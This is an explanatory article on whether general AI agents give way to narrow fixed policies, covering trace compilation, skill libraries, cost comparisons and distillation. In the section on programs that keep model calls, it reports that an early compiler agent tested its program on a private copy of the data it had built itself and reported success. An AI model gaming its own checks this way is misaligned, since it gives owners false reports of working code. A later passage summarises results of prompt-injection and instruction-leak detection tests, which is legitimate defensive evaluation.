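# Whether general AI agents are replaced by narrow fixed policies once tasks stabilize

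## General agents, fixed policies and what would count as narrowing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step of a task, uses a software tool to carry it out and reads the result. Because the model chooses the steps, one agent can do many kinds of work that nobody programmed it for. But much of the work people give to agents is repetitive, and a far simpler stored procedure, which runs the same way every time, can also handle a recurring task. Engineers and researchers disagree about how far stored procedures will replace general agents once tasks stabilize. The answer affects what AI costs, how easily people can inspect it and which of its risks remain.

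A company that receives a thousand supplier invoices a month has to match each one to its order, compare the amounts, enter the bill in the accounts and schedule the payment. An agent can do this from a short instruction. It opens the invoice, works out how the accounting software stores orders, finds the right one and checks that its entry went through. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave agents roughly this kind of job in Odoo, a business-management system. The agents had login details and rough examples of five record types but no full documentation, so they had to work out how the system was organized. On the easy jobs, such as creating sales orders and generating invoices, a model from 2025 already scored above 80%. But an agent that keeps nothing from one invoice to the next has to work out the system again each time.

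The stored procedure for the same job is a script, in which a programmer (or the agent) specifies once where the order number is, which table to search and how large a difference in amounts to tolerate. Each invoice then costs almost nothing to process, until a supplier moves the order number to another part of the page. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off with a phone alarm that its owner wants to shift every week. The agent can handle any phrasing but runs the whole procedure at full cost each time, while the script costs almost nothing to run but will probably break on the first request that names a different alarm.

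A *general agent* is an AI system built on a broad model that chooses its own steps, using tools, across many kinds of task. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which a shared core uses interchangeable tools and memory. A *fixed policy* is a stored rule from inputs to actions that does one kind of task and does not re-plan. It may be code, a small model or a table of control settings. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) instead distinguishes generalist systems, which explore freely, from specialist systems, which follow a constrained workflow for one class of tasks. Such a specialist may still call a large model at every step, so it may not be a fixed policy.

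Each run of an agent leaves a *trace*, a record of its reasoning, its tool calls with their arguments, and the results. Fixed policies are usually built from traces. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) complain that agents keep rediscovering procedures they have already carried out, and they turn traces into mostly deterministic programs to avoid this.

A task is *stable* while new cases differ from old ones only in values that the procedure already has a place for, such as another supplier or another amount. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their programs under a strict version of this condition, in which the test cases had new users, databases and dates, but every wording of the request had already occurred in the traces. Office work is seldom that uniform. Stability also depends on what is doing the task, since a new date format changes the task for a script that reads only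 the old format but not for an agent.

### Three things an owner can fix

The owner of a system can fix the order of its steps, the weights of its model, or its whole behaviour, but fixing one does not fix the others.

It is easiest to see whether the order of steps is fixed. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, separates workflows, in which code written beforehand determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A model may still carry out individual steps in a workflow. The three tasks that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled into programs all run in a fixed order, but they differ in how much they use a model. The program for deleting songs by release year makes no model calls, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The program for following artists of some genre makes one call, to match the genre in the request to a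 genre in the database, and the alarm program makes two.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Companies normally don't change them while a model is in use, so even the most general agent runs on frozen weights, and freezing alone doesn't make a model narrow. Training a model for one job narrows it, for instance when a small "student" model learns to reproduce a large "teacher" model's outputs on invoices. A model with general weights can also be used for narrow work. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, describes the typical agent as a large model that prompts and surrounding code restrict to a small part of its abilities.

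A system's whole behaviour is fixed when someone has chosen in advance which action it takes for each input. The song program and a thermostat are examples.

A fixed policy can contain a general model, and a general agent can contain a fixed policy. The artist program is a fixed program that uses a model's judgement at one point. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes the reverse. Staff noticed that Claude, the company's model, kept writing the same script to put slides into the house style, and asked it to save the script as a tool. The agent still chooses its steps, but one of the steps it can choose is now a fixed policy. Whether the script has "replaced" the agent in a case like this depends on which part of the work is meant.

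### Solving a problem anew and reusing an answer

Beren Millidge's 2022 post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains the distinction between direct and amortized optimizers for AI safety readers. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises. The standard example is a chess program that searches the tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from examples of situations and good responses, then maps each new situation directly to a response. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, collecting the examples and learning from them takes a lot of work, which is spread over many later uses that each take little.

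In symbols, let $x$ be a situation, $a$ a possible action and $R(x,a)$ the value of taking that action there. Direct optimization computes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a R(x,a)$$

again for every new $x$. Amortized optimization takes known pairs $(x_i, a_i)$ and chooses the parameters $\phi$ of some function $f_\phi$ so as to minimize the total error

$$\sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i), a_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the function's answer lies from the known good one. From then on the response to a new $x$ is simply $f_\phi(x)$, and no search takes place.

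With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer finds the best action, while the amortized one finds the best summary of its examples, which may not contain the best action. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation. An amortized player needs millions of games, and outside the range of those games it depends on how well the learned function generalizes. Practical systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, the Go program, used learned guesses to decide which moves to search and to judge positions without playing them out. According to the cognitive science that Millidge summarizes, people do something similar. They rely on habit in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

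In the LessWrong discussion of *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, a reader asked how to classify "write a program to solve the problem for you" and suggested that it might be a form of amortization. That seems right for the invoice script, because somebody solved the problem once, when writing it, and each run reuses the result. Amortization fits less well when a program contains a search, such as a delivery-routing script that looks for the shortest route every morning. That script still counts as a fixed policy in the sense used here, because it searches only over routes, not over which job to do or how to do it.

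General agents also combine direct and amortized optimization. Training a language model is amortization on a very large scale, and Millidge treats step-by-step reasoning in words as a very basic kind of direct optimization added to it. Another reader in the same discussion expected people to build direct optimizers out of amortized models, as in AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop. Today's agents fit that description fairly well. A later commentary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which suits this subject better than two separate categories. Replacing an agent with a script or a small trained model moves a task towards the amortized end, where the answer is looked up more than worked out.

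On safety, Millidge concluded that an amortized system's behaviour should stay close to what it learned from, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Readers objected that almost any system can be described as modelling a distribution of examples, so fitting that description does not by itself make a system benign. Some also suspected that large networks already do something close to search internally. Both objections are strongest for large networks and much weaker for a hundred lines of code that a person can read.

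### A machine that stored its own solutions

The idea of a general problem-solver that saves its answers is about as old as AI programming. In 1968 Donald Michie proposed "memo functions", which store results for reuse, and by 1972 the planning program STRIPS was saving sequences of actions as single "macro-operators". The most thorough early version was Soar, a system meant to be capable of general intelligent behaviour. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) gave it a single learning mechanism in *Chunking in Soar*.

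Soar's long-term memory consists of if-then rules. At each decision, all the rules that match the current situation fire together and produce preferences, for example that one move is better than another. If the preferences determine a move, Soar makes it. If they don't, for example because two moves tie or no rule proposes one, Soar has reached an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse and applies all its problem-solving to that subgoal.

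When the subgoal succeeds, Soar builds a new rule, called a chunk. The rule's "if" part contains the features of the situation that the problem-solving relied on, and its "then" part contains the result. Soar replaces the names of particular objects with variables so that the rule can apply to similar objects. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, Soar might resolve a tie between two moves by trying each one. The next time the same features occur, the new rule fires at once, so the tie does not arise and Soar skips the search. Rosenbloom and Newell had earlier used chunks to model human practice, in which the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of times a person has done it.

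When no chunk matches, Soar reaches an impasse again and goes back to solving the problem. The conditions of each rule work as a *guard*, a check that the situation is one the stored answer was built for, and general problem-solving is the *fallback*. So a practised Soar could handle nearly every familiar case by rule and still be as general as it was before it learned any rules. Anthropic's slide script has the same structure, except that people spotted the repetition in that case.

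### Measuring narrowing

Anyone who claims that deployed AI is becoming narrower should specify the measure. Four measures are practical: fixed policies' share of runs, their share of task types, their share of spending, and whether the system can still call a general model.

The share of runs handled by fixed policies can be very different from the share of task types they cover, even in the same office. Suppose scripts handle 990 of 1,000 invoices and a general agent handles the ten odd ones, such as a bill in an unfamiliar currency or a credit note misfiled as an invoice. Measured by runs, the office is 99% narrow. But if the 990 invoices are all one type and the other ten are each a different type, fixed policies cover only one of eleven task types, or 9%.

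The artist task of García-Carrasco and colleagues gives realistic prices of $0.002247 per agent run and $0.000023 per run of the compiled program. At those prices, 990 program runs cost about 2.3 cents and ten agent runs cost about 2.2 cents, so about half the spending goes on 1% of the invoices. The agent's true share would probably be higher, because odd cases take an agent longer. If each odd case cost three times as much, the agent would account for three quarters of the spending. An agent also built the program, at a cost of 7 cents. Including that, general models account for about four fifths of the first month's spending even at the original prices, though the building cost matters less as the months go by.

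The last measure is whether a general agent remains in use at all, and it may be the most important of the four for oversight and risk. This office still has one, because every unfamiliar case goes to a system that chooses its own steps. If the company canceled the agent and sent the ten unusual invoices to a clerk, scripts would still handle 99% of runs, but the office would no longer have any general AI. A survey that counted only runs would give the same result in both cases.

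### Two predictions

One camp expects deployed AI to drift towards narrow controllers. The NVIDIA paper, the best-known statement of this view, argues that most uses of language models in agents are repetitive and tightly specified, that models small enough for an ordinary consumer device are good enough for them, and that serving such a model costs ten to thirty times less than serving a large one. Developers would call large models sparingly, for cases that need general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also argues for small models as the default and large ones as a selective fallback. If this camp is right, the requests in a company's logs should fall into a modest number of recurring groups, and the large model's share of calls should decline as specialized replacements take over one group after another.

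The NVIDIA paper includes arguments against its own position. A large model may understand any given task better than a small one of the same generation. Providers can also keep a general model in constant use more easily than a specialized one, which lowers its cost per request. The paper leaves this economic question open and acknowledges that new generations of agents had so far continued to use general models.

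The opposing camp expects deployed AI to stay general. Anthropic reports that it stopped building separate agents for separate fields and now pairs one general agent with a library of "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that the agent opens when a task needs them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to a general model, but its post describes a change in its own practice. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar forecast after watching agents fail at complicated business tasks. They think special-purpose tools and guardrails will help for now, but that each one fixes a single kind of failure, and that general methods have tended to win in the history of AI. On this view, the same few general models should be used for more and more kinds of work, with the specialization kept in files that anyone can edit.

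In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for parts of financial research tasks in a simulated market. A generalist with all four available tools did not drive out the specialists, which kept winning auctions. The specialists' advantage came from prompts and search habits tuned to one subproblem, so the result supports specializing agents but doesn't establish whether fixed policies should replace them.

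The narrow and general camps partly agree. NVIDIA's researchers keep a large model on call, and Anthropic's skills consist partly of scripts, so both camps could accept an office where scripts handle 990 invoices and an agent handles the other ten. They disagree about what will happen to cases like those ten. The narrow camp expects each unusual case to recur until somebody writes a script for it, and expects spending on general models to shrink as a result. The general camp expects new kinds of work to reach the agent at least as fast as scripts take over the old kinds.

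## Compiling an agent's past runs into a program

How fast scripts take over recurring cases depends partly on how much work they take to write. Programmers can write them by hand, but in 2026 several research groups built systems that do most of the writing automatically, usually from traces of an agent that has already done the job. They call this *compilation*, after the compilers that translate source code into something a computer can run directly. The systems turn traces, or a description of the task, into a program that runs with few or no model calls. The compiler is usually a language model too, so in a sense a general agent writes the program that replaces it.

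### From traces to a program

El Yadouni and Li published the most explicit procedure, ten steps that a strong language model follows as it reads the traces. One of their examples is requesting money through Venmo, a payment app. They had three traces of this task, with 34 calls to the apps' functions in total.

The compiler first groups the traces by task, comparing the wording of the requests and the tool calls that followed. It favors groups that are too small over ones that are too large, because splitting one task into two groups still produces two working programs, while mixing two tasks in one group spoils every later step. It doesn't compile groups with fewer than three runs.

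Next, the compiler removes steps the agent took only to work out how to do the task. In the Venmo traces, about half the calls looked up how some function works, which a finished program doesn't need to do. Repeated calls are harder to sort out. The compiler compares their arguments, since counting the calls doesn't help. If the agent logged in twice, the second time with a corrected password, the first attempt was a mistake and only the second stays. If it searched for seven songs by seven different titles, all seven searches stay. If it sent the same query for page 0, page 1 and page 2, the program needs a loop.

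The third step is to establish which calls need the result of an earlier call. The order in a trace is poor evidence for this, because an agent may do two unrelated things one after the other. Suppose call $b$ uses some value $v$. The compiler records that $b$ depends on an earlier call $a$ only if

1. it can trace $v$ to the output of $a$, and
2. nothing else could have supplied $v$: not the user's request, the agent's fixed instructions, a default setting or any other earlier call.

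Logging in to Venmo, for example, returns an access token, a long code that the app requires with every payment request. No user would type this code and no other call returns it, so the payment request depends on the login. The compiler has to check all earlier calls, since in one trace the agent used a password it had read nine calls before. If a value could still plausibly have come from a second source, the compiler marks the link as "suspected" and doesn't use it to order the program's steps.

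Then the compiler sorts the values. Some are constants, which stay the same in every run. Some are inputs from the request, such as the amount of money. Others are copied from an earlier result or are transforms, which code can compute from known values. The rest are open judgements, and the program calls a model only for these. The sorting takes care because a value such as the access token may look like a constant even though it expires. The program has to copy a fresh token from each login.

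Finally, the compiler writes the smallest program that the traces support, checks it against the analysis and repairs it a limited number of times. It must not produce a program if an action is irreversible and the traces don't determine which action to take. The instructions forbid leaving that choice to a model at run time, because that model would have even less evidence than the compiler.

### What the traces settled and what they left open

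El Yadouni and Li tested the dependency rule on 3,350 synthetic conversations about travel, for which reference code shows the true dependencies. A simple program that applies part of the rule found 94.3% of the real dependencies, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. When each call was linked to the one just before it, only 58.4% of the links were real.

These figures are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem, because the simple program's accuracy came mostly from a good guess about timing and hardly from ruling out alternatives. After the program had excluded the impossible sources, about eight candidates remained for each value on average, and it picked the most recent. When it picked at random instead, precision fell to 0.403. A language model that followed the full rule got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but this was a single run, and nobody recorded the model's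 version.

The compiled Venmo program needs 11 calls for the three requests, down from 34. To see whether it works on new cases, the researchers held out each request in turn and let the program use only the ways of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two traces. The traces came from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. AppWorld has seven tests for each request, which check the final state of the accounts. Two of the three runs passed all seven. In the third, the recipient was in the phone's contacts but not among the user's Venmo friends, and the agent hadn't looked in the contacts in either of the other traces. The program stopped without requesting money from anyone and passed one test, for a total of 15 out of 21. The researchers transcribed the program into code by hand and wrote the part that reads the request, so the score doesn't measure the compiler alone.

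They first concluded from the traces that the program needed both ways of finding a recipient, but when they ran it, looking in the phone's contacts worked for all three requests. The traces couldn't reveal this because a trace records only the path the agent took, not others that would have worked.

The other task was to apply the songs on a to-do list to a Spotify playlist, and the compiler refused to produce a program. In all three traces the agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, and the log had merged the functions for viewing, adding and removing under one name. Nothing showed whether the songs should be added or removed. The refusal was correct, but a log with the original function names would probably have made this clear, so anyone who wants to compile an agent's work has a reason to keep complete logs.

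Across 56 recurring AppWorld tasks, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up 51% of the calls in the median task, which suggests that many calls could be removed. El Yadouni and Li tried to compile only two of these tasks, so the share that their compiler would reject is unknown.

### Programs that keep a few model calls

García-Carrasco and colleagues also worked in AppWorld, but they ran their programs automatically and measured what everything cost. Each step in their programs has one of three types, according to what it can produce:

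- An EXECUTE step calls a function or computes a value in ordinary code.
- A DECIDE step has a model choose from a list of answers, or give a score or a probability. An answer that isn't on the list stops the program with an error.
- A GENERATE step has a model write something freely, such as a summary.

The program selects each next step by code or by a choice from a list, never by free text, so a reader can see every possible path before the program runs.

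The compiler was an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same model that had produced the traces. It received the traces, a specification of the program format and a copy of AppWorld that contained only the traced cases, but no description of the task. It wrote a program, ran it in the simulated apps, compared the resulting changes with those in the traces and repaired the program until they matched.

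Such self-testing sometimes went wrong in early attempts. One compile used the traces to build a private copy of the artist data, ran its program on that copy and reported success. Another made every change correctly but left out the call that marks the task complete in AppWorld. The researchers fixed both problems by adding to the written instructions, and all the final results come from the corrected version.

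They compiled the artist, alarm and song tasks described earlier and tested each program on ten held-out cases.

| | Artists | Alarms | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases solved, program | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cases solved, agent | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs, program | $0.023 | $0.034 | $0 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs, agent | $2.25 | $1.57 | $4.11 |
| Median time per run, program | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
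| Median time per run, agent | 46 s | 38 s | 62 s |
| Cost of compiling | $0.070 | $0.041 | $0.050 |
| Cost of compiling plus traces | $0.110 | $0.063 | $0.126 |
| Runs needed to repay both | 50 | 41 | 31 |

Over all 30 cases, the median program run was 98 times cheaper and about 76 times faster than the median agent run. Each compile took three to five minutes. The last row includes the traces in the cost of building the program. An owner whose agent has already been doing the task has those traces and, on the same figures, would recover the cost of compiling after about 32, 27 and 13 runs.

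The difference between 30 solved cases and 29 is not meaningful. In the case it failed, the agent set the right alarm to the right time but also returned a time where the test expected no answer.

Nearly all the savings come from no longer rereading the agent's context. An agent run took in about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text and providers charge for it), against 452 for the program. The DECIDE steps used a small, cheap model made for such choices. When the researchers gave the same choices to DeepSeek, the programs solved the same 30 cases, and a run cost seven times as much but still only a twentieth of the agent's cost. The size of the model therefore hardly matters once so few choices remain. Another variant dropped the compiled program, put all the traces of a task into one prompt and had the model write a new script for every request. This also solved all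 30 cases, but at three times the agent's cost, because the model had to read the traces again each time.

With three traces, all the programs solved all their cases. With one trace, the artist program still solved all ten, but the alarm program solved 4 of 10 and the song program 2 of 10. The single traces included only one alarm, one direction and one kind of comparison (such as "before 2021"), and the compiler made these fixed parts of the procedure because a single trace doesn't show that they vary.

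Three traces won't be enough in general. These tasks have only six or eight different wordings each, and every wording in the tests appeared in the full set of traces. More traces of the same kind wouldn't help if requests differed in a way those traces never showed. The tests also had only ten cases per task. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate as low as 90%.

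The compiler's results were fairly consistent. The researchers compiled each task three times from the same traces, and all nine programs solved all their cases, though they ranged from 13 to 20 steps and differed in which steps used code and which used model calls.

### Compiling from a description

A compiler can also start from a written description of the task. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), this description is a structured text file that lists the steps of a workflow. A model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines, which fit into templates that programmers have already tested. The finished program must then pass four checks, which cover its security, its syntax, whether it runs and whether its output is correct.

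The first test used 400 requests from a function-calling benchmark, in which a system has to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. The compiled programs completed 384, or 96%. The other 16 failed the check for correct output, so an owner would have caught them before using them. But that check compares the output with known correct answers, and an owner who wants the same protection has to collect some. Compiling took 9,600 tokens and a direct model call takes 552, so a program saves tokens overall from about the 17th or 18th use.

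The second test is closer to the office with a thousand invoices. It used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them poorly scanned. Code alone, using fixed text patterns, found only 20.3% of the key fields, such as invoice number, date and total, and about a tenth of the customer names. Trooskens and colleagues then compiled a program that runs its steps in a fixed order but uses a model to read each field. This program found 80.0% of the key fields, the same as a model working directly on the whole invoice, and 80.4% of the line items, compared with the direct model's 74.5%. Its median time per invoice was 2.7 seconds, less than half the time the model took when used directly, but about one in ten invoices needed retries, which raised the average to 10.3 seconds.

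So the simple invoice script works when its author knows the supplier's layout, but for invoices in general the saving is much smaller, because the model still has to read every one.

The security tests had mixed results. A filter for prompt injection (text planted in a document to hijack the model that reads it) caught 95.8% of the attacks in a set of 30 inputs. The check on generated code flagged 15 of 20 deliberately insecure programs and none of 20 harmless ones. A detector for leaked instructions caught only 12.5% of leaks in a simulation. The insecure programs that the code check missed are the most worrying result for compilation, because a flaw that gets through will recur in every later run.

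*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a way to compile a website task into a script with a single model call. Software first strips the page's code of everything invisible or decorative. The model then takes what remains, along with the user's request, and writes a script of clicks, loops and fields to extract, which a person reviews before it runs. The call produced a valid script in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings, 8 of 10 at filling in forms and 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a site. These scripts gave the right result in 95% to 98% of runs. Each script cost between $0.002 and $0.092. Chundru, who works for the automation company Selfotix, compares this with $150 for an agent that visits 500 profiles, but calculated the $150 from assumed page sizes. The test pages were private, so nobody else can repeat the trials.

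### Why a description and a trace work better together

Chundru's model had access to the page it was writing for, but a compiler given only instructions must rely on assumptions about what its program will encounter. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of compilation on 87 tasks, each with written instructions for the agent. When a model compiled the instructions before anyone had run the task, compiling and running once used 1.24 times as many tokens per task as letting the agent follow the instructions. On 32 tasks, a compiled program visibly failed and the agent had to recover. On ten others, a program returned a wrong answer without raising an error, which is worse because nothing prompted a recovery.

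The same researchers then gave the compiler the instructions plus one completed run, and had it replay each program in a fresh copy of the task before storing it. Repeating the request took 81% fewer tokens with one Claude model and 74% fewer with a stronger one, at about the same quality. The savings made up for the compiling after 1.1 and 1.5 reuses, respectively. One run was enough, unlike in the alarm and song tasks, presumably because the instructions already described the general procedure. The token savings are for exact repeats of a request, which are an easier test than new cases.

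In *FlashScript*, Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of information directly. Their method turns a successful run into ordinary code that calls a model at a few fixed points. Each call must return a particular type of value, such as yes or no. In their example, an analyst has an agent update a workbook of rental listings every Monday and flag likely scams. The program can call a model to interpret the request ("LA" means the Los Angeles sheet), to make a judgement partway through (is this listing a scam?) and to write the closing summary.

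Three techniques then reduce the number of model calls. The program can store an answer from the earlier run and reuse it as long as some condition holds. For example, it can look up "LA" in a table and call the model only for names that aren't there. It can replace a judgement with a rule, such as flagging any listing that asks for payment by Venmo or Zelle before a viewing. It can also put several independent questions into one call.

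The researchers tested this on 120 data-analysis tasks in WorkBench, a simulated workplace. Every program gave the right result in every run, while an agent with written instructions got 97% right and used about 70 times as many input tokens. When a prompt contained up to ten requests, the agent's accuracy fell to about 23%, while the programs still made no mistakes. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, whereas the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had written the programs. A stronger agent would probably have come closer to the programs' accuracy, but not to their low cost.

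Sabouri and colleagues tested how much the programs depended on the trace by having some written from the trace alone, some from the template of the request alone and some from both. The template is the request with gaps for the parts that change, such as the metric, the threshold and the date. Programs written from the trace alone worked on the case they came from but failed on some new ones. Those written from the template alone solved every case, including 108 that had not been used to write them. The only effect of adding the trace to the template was to reduce the average number of model calls per run from 1.8 to 1.5.

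A trace can even be misleading, because an agent can reach the right answer by the wrong method. One template asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but the agent in the example run compared sums. The grader accepted the run because both methods happened to give the same answer. The written instructions drawn from that run kept the wrong method, and an agent that followed them got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for an agent without instructions. The model that wrote the program also had the template, and it detected the error.

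These results conflict less than they appear to, because compiling a task requires information about both which parts of the task vary and how the software behaves. A template shows the varying parts directly, and they can also be inferred from several different traces. Learning how the software behaves takes a run or a close look at the software. The WorkBench compiler had descriptions of all the tools, so it didn't need a run. The compiler of Ni and colleagues had no observations of its environment, so its program had to rely on guesses. Requiring repeated successes also gives some protection against compiling a run that succeeded by luck. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system for handling IT failures that converts a procedure into a fixed workflow only after it has succeeded repeatedly. The paper presents the agent's exploration as a way to discover such workflows, with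 the agent still available for new problems.

### Skill libraries, which keep the agent in charge

An older way to reuse past work leaves the decisions to the agent's model. The best-known example is *Voyager* (2023), which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Whenever it learned to do something, such as making a tool, it saved the code in a library. For each new goal, it retrieved the relevant code and added it to GPT-4's prompt along with the state of the game, and GPT-4 wrote the next piece of code. The library made the agent more capable over time, but GPT-4 still made every decision. García-Carrasco and colleagues distinguish retrieved skills, which are input for a model that still decides each step, from compiled workflows, which run without the model. *PreAct* (2026) compiles its workflows by storing a run on a graphical screen as a small program, and a successful replay uses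 no model.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of functions using many of the techniques of a compiler. It looks for patterns shared by many traces, in tasks where the software has a limited number of states and each action has a predictable effect. In one trace, an agent opens two drawers, then checks a desk and a bed before it finds a book. In another, it checks two shelves and two drawers and finds a mug. Both traces fit a loop in which the agent goes to the next place, opens it if it is closed, and stops when the object is there. The system writes this loop as a function, tests it on other tasks and adds it to the library. An agent then chooses when to call it.

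On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the system needed only five functions. An earlier method, which drew its functions from individual traces, had produced 110, and three quarters of the calls to them ended in errors. Without the step that merges patterns across traces, the system ended up with 43 overlapping functions, and success fell from 99% to 53%.

The library helped weak models most. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 54.5% to 98.5% on ALFWorld when it used functions that the larger GPT-4o had helped to produce. GPT-4o itself rose from 96.3% to 99.3% on ALFWorld and from 23.9% to 29.1% on WebArena, a harder set of tasks on realistic websites.

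With GPT-4o, however, costs barely changed. The cost of a household task fell from 1.09 cents to 1.07, and a web task became about 5% more expensive even though the agent took fewer turns. The prompt still includes the description of every function, and the model still chooses each step. A library like this is attractive to an owner who wants better results from a cheap model, but it does little for one who wants to stop paying for the same reasoning every day. By the measures set out earlier, the system is still a general agent with some fixed policies among its tools.

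### What would not compile

The number of model calls each of the three AppWorld programs needs depends on how the request refers to things, not on the program's length. "Released before 2021" gives the year itself, so code can extract it along with the word "before". "Classical artists" refers to a genre, and genres exist only as labels in the music app's database. The labels in a future database can't be known at compile time, so the artist program needs one model call to choose among the labels it finds. If the model wrote the genre freely, it could produce one that the database doesn't have.

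This kind of limit depends partly on the app. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that if the music app could search by genre, the program could send it the genre and wouldn't need the model. The limit also depends on the compiler. One of the two model calls in the alarm program only determines whether the alarm should move earlier or later, and a different compiler might have handled that in code.

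*Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for which steps can become code. A step qualifies if its inputs and outputs have an explicit form, its procedure is clear, the program can observe whether the conditions for it hold, and the result can be checked independently. Steps that depend on context or open-ended interpretation stay with the agent. *SIGIL* (2026) likewise requires a faithful compiler to keep model judgement wherever a step depends on meaning, and to avoid fixing parts of a procedure that were left open.

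Judgements with no closed list of answers, such as how to reply to a customer, fail this test, and better software won't change that. The lack of a list also makes checking difficult. A compiler can compare the state of a database with the state in a trace, but for free text, García-Carrasco and colleagues' system can check only the format. An owner can still replace such a judgement with a rule, as with the rental scams, but the program will then miss any scam that doesn't ask for money in the expected words.

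These experiments provide little evidence about how programs handle such judgements. The three main AppWorld programs contain no GENERATE steps. In the WorkBench programs, the compiler turned every mid-task judgement into a rule, so the remaining model calls only interpreted requests and phrased replies. Guo and colleagues state that their method offers no benefit for writing or reading comprehension. The 70-fold and 98-fold savings therefore apply to tasks that were already nearly rule-based.

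Compiling an agent's runs into a program can still save a lot of tokens and time when some steps need judgement, if most of the other work is routine. Vivek Haldar, who blogs about such tools, had an agent that searched his old posts every day for one worth sharing again and drafted a short text about it. He gave a strong model the traces of those runs and had it write a program. The program used a model only to choose the post and write the draft, and he kept the same model for both steps. Token use fell by 94% and running time by 87%. He found the drafts about as good as before, but he was the only judge, and he often doesn't post them.

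## Distilling an agent into a smaller model

When a step needs open-ended judgement, such as reading a poorly scanned invoice or deciding how to answer a customer, code cannot replace the large model, but a smaller model sometimes can, at a fraction of the cost. The usual method is *distillation*, in which the agent's owner runs the large model (the teacher) on many examples of the task and trains the smaller model (the student) to reproduce its outputs.

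### The teacher's probabilities as targets

Suppose a model has to decide what to do with an invoice for slightly more than the order amount. It assigns probabilities of 0.7 to paying, 0.2 to asking the supplier and 0.1 to passing the invoice to a manager. An ordinary training example would record only "pay" as the right answer. A distillation example includes all three probabilities, so the smaller model can also learn that the case was fairly close and that asking the supplier was the second-best choice.

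The name "distillation" and the standard recipe come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They pointed out that a good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot. These small probabilities contain information about how the classifier generalizes, which a plain label leaves out.

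The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the student gives the three options 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.2355-0.0811-0.0693=0.0851$$

or about 0.085 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The loss is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training moves the student's raw score for each option in proportion to $p_i-q_i$, which is +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 in this case, so paying becomes more likely and the other two options less likely.

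A very confident teacher causes a problem, because its probabilities for the wrong answers are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At $T=2$, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same temperature and runs at $T=1$ after training.

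On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 resembles from the large network's probabilities for other digits.

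A language model produces one token at a time, so the loss compares the two models' probabilities at each token and averages over the text. If the owner can't see the teacher's probabilities, the student can train on the teacher's text alone, which amounts to giving each token the teacher wrote a probability of 1.

### Copying a game player

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied the method to agents. Each teacher was a network that had learned to play one Atari game by estimating how many points would follow from each possible move. The researchers turned these estimates into probabilities at a very low temperature, 0.01, because the expected points for a good move and a bad one often differ only slightly.

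Across ten games, students a quarter of the teachers' size outscored them on average, and students 15 times smaller than the teachers did about as well as them. The smallest student had 62,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 4% of the teacher's, and reached 84% of its score. In earlier work, small networks that learned the games without a teacher had done considerably worse. Small networks could represent a good policy but had trouble learning one on their own, which is a good reason to have a large model learn a task first.

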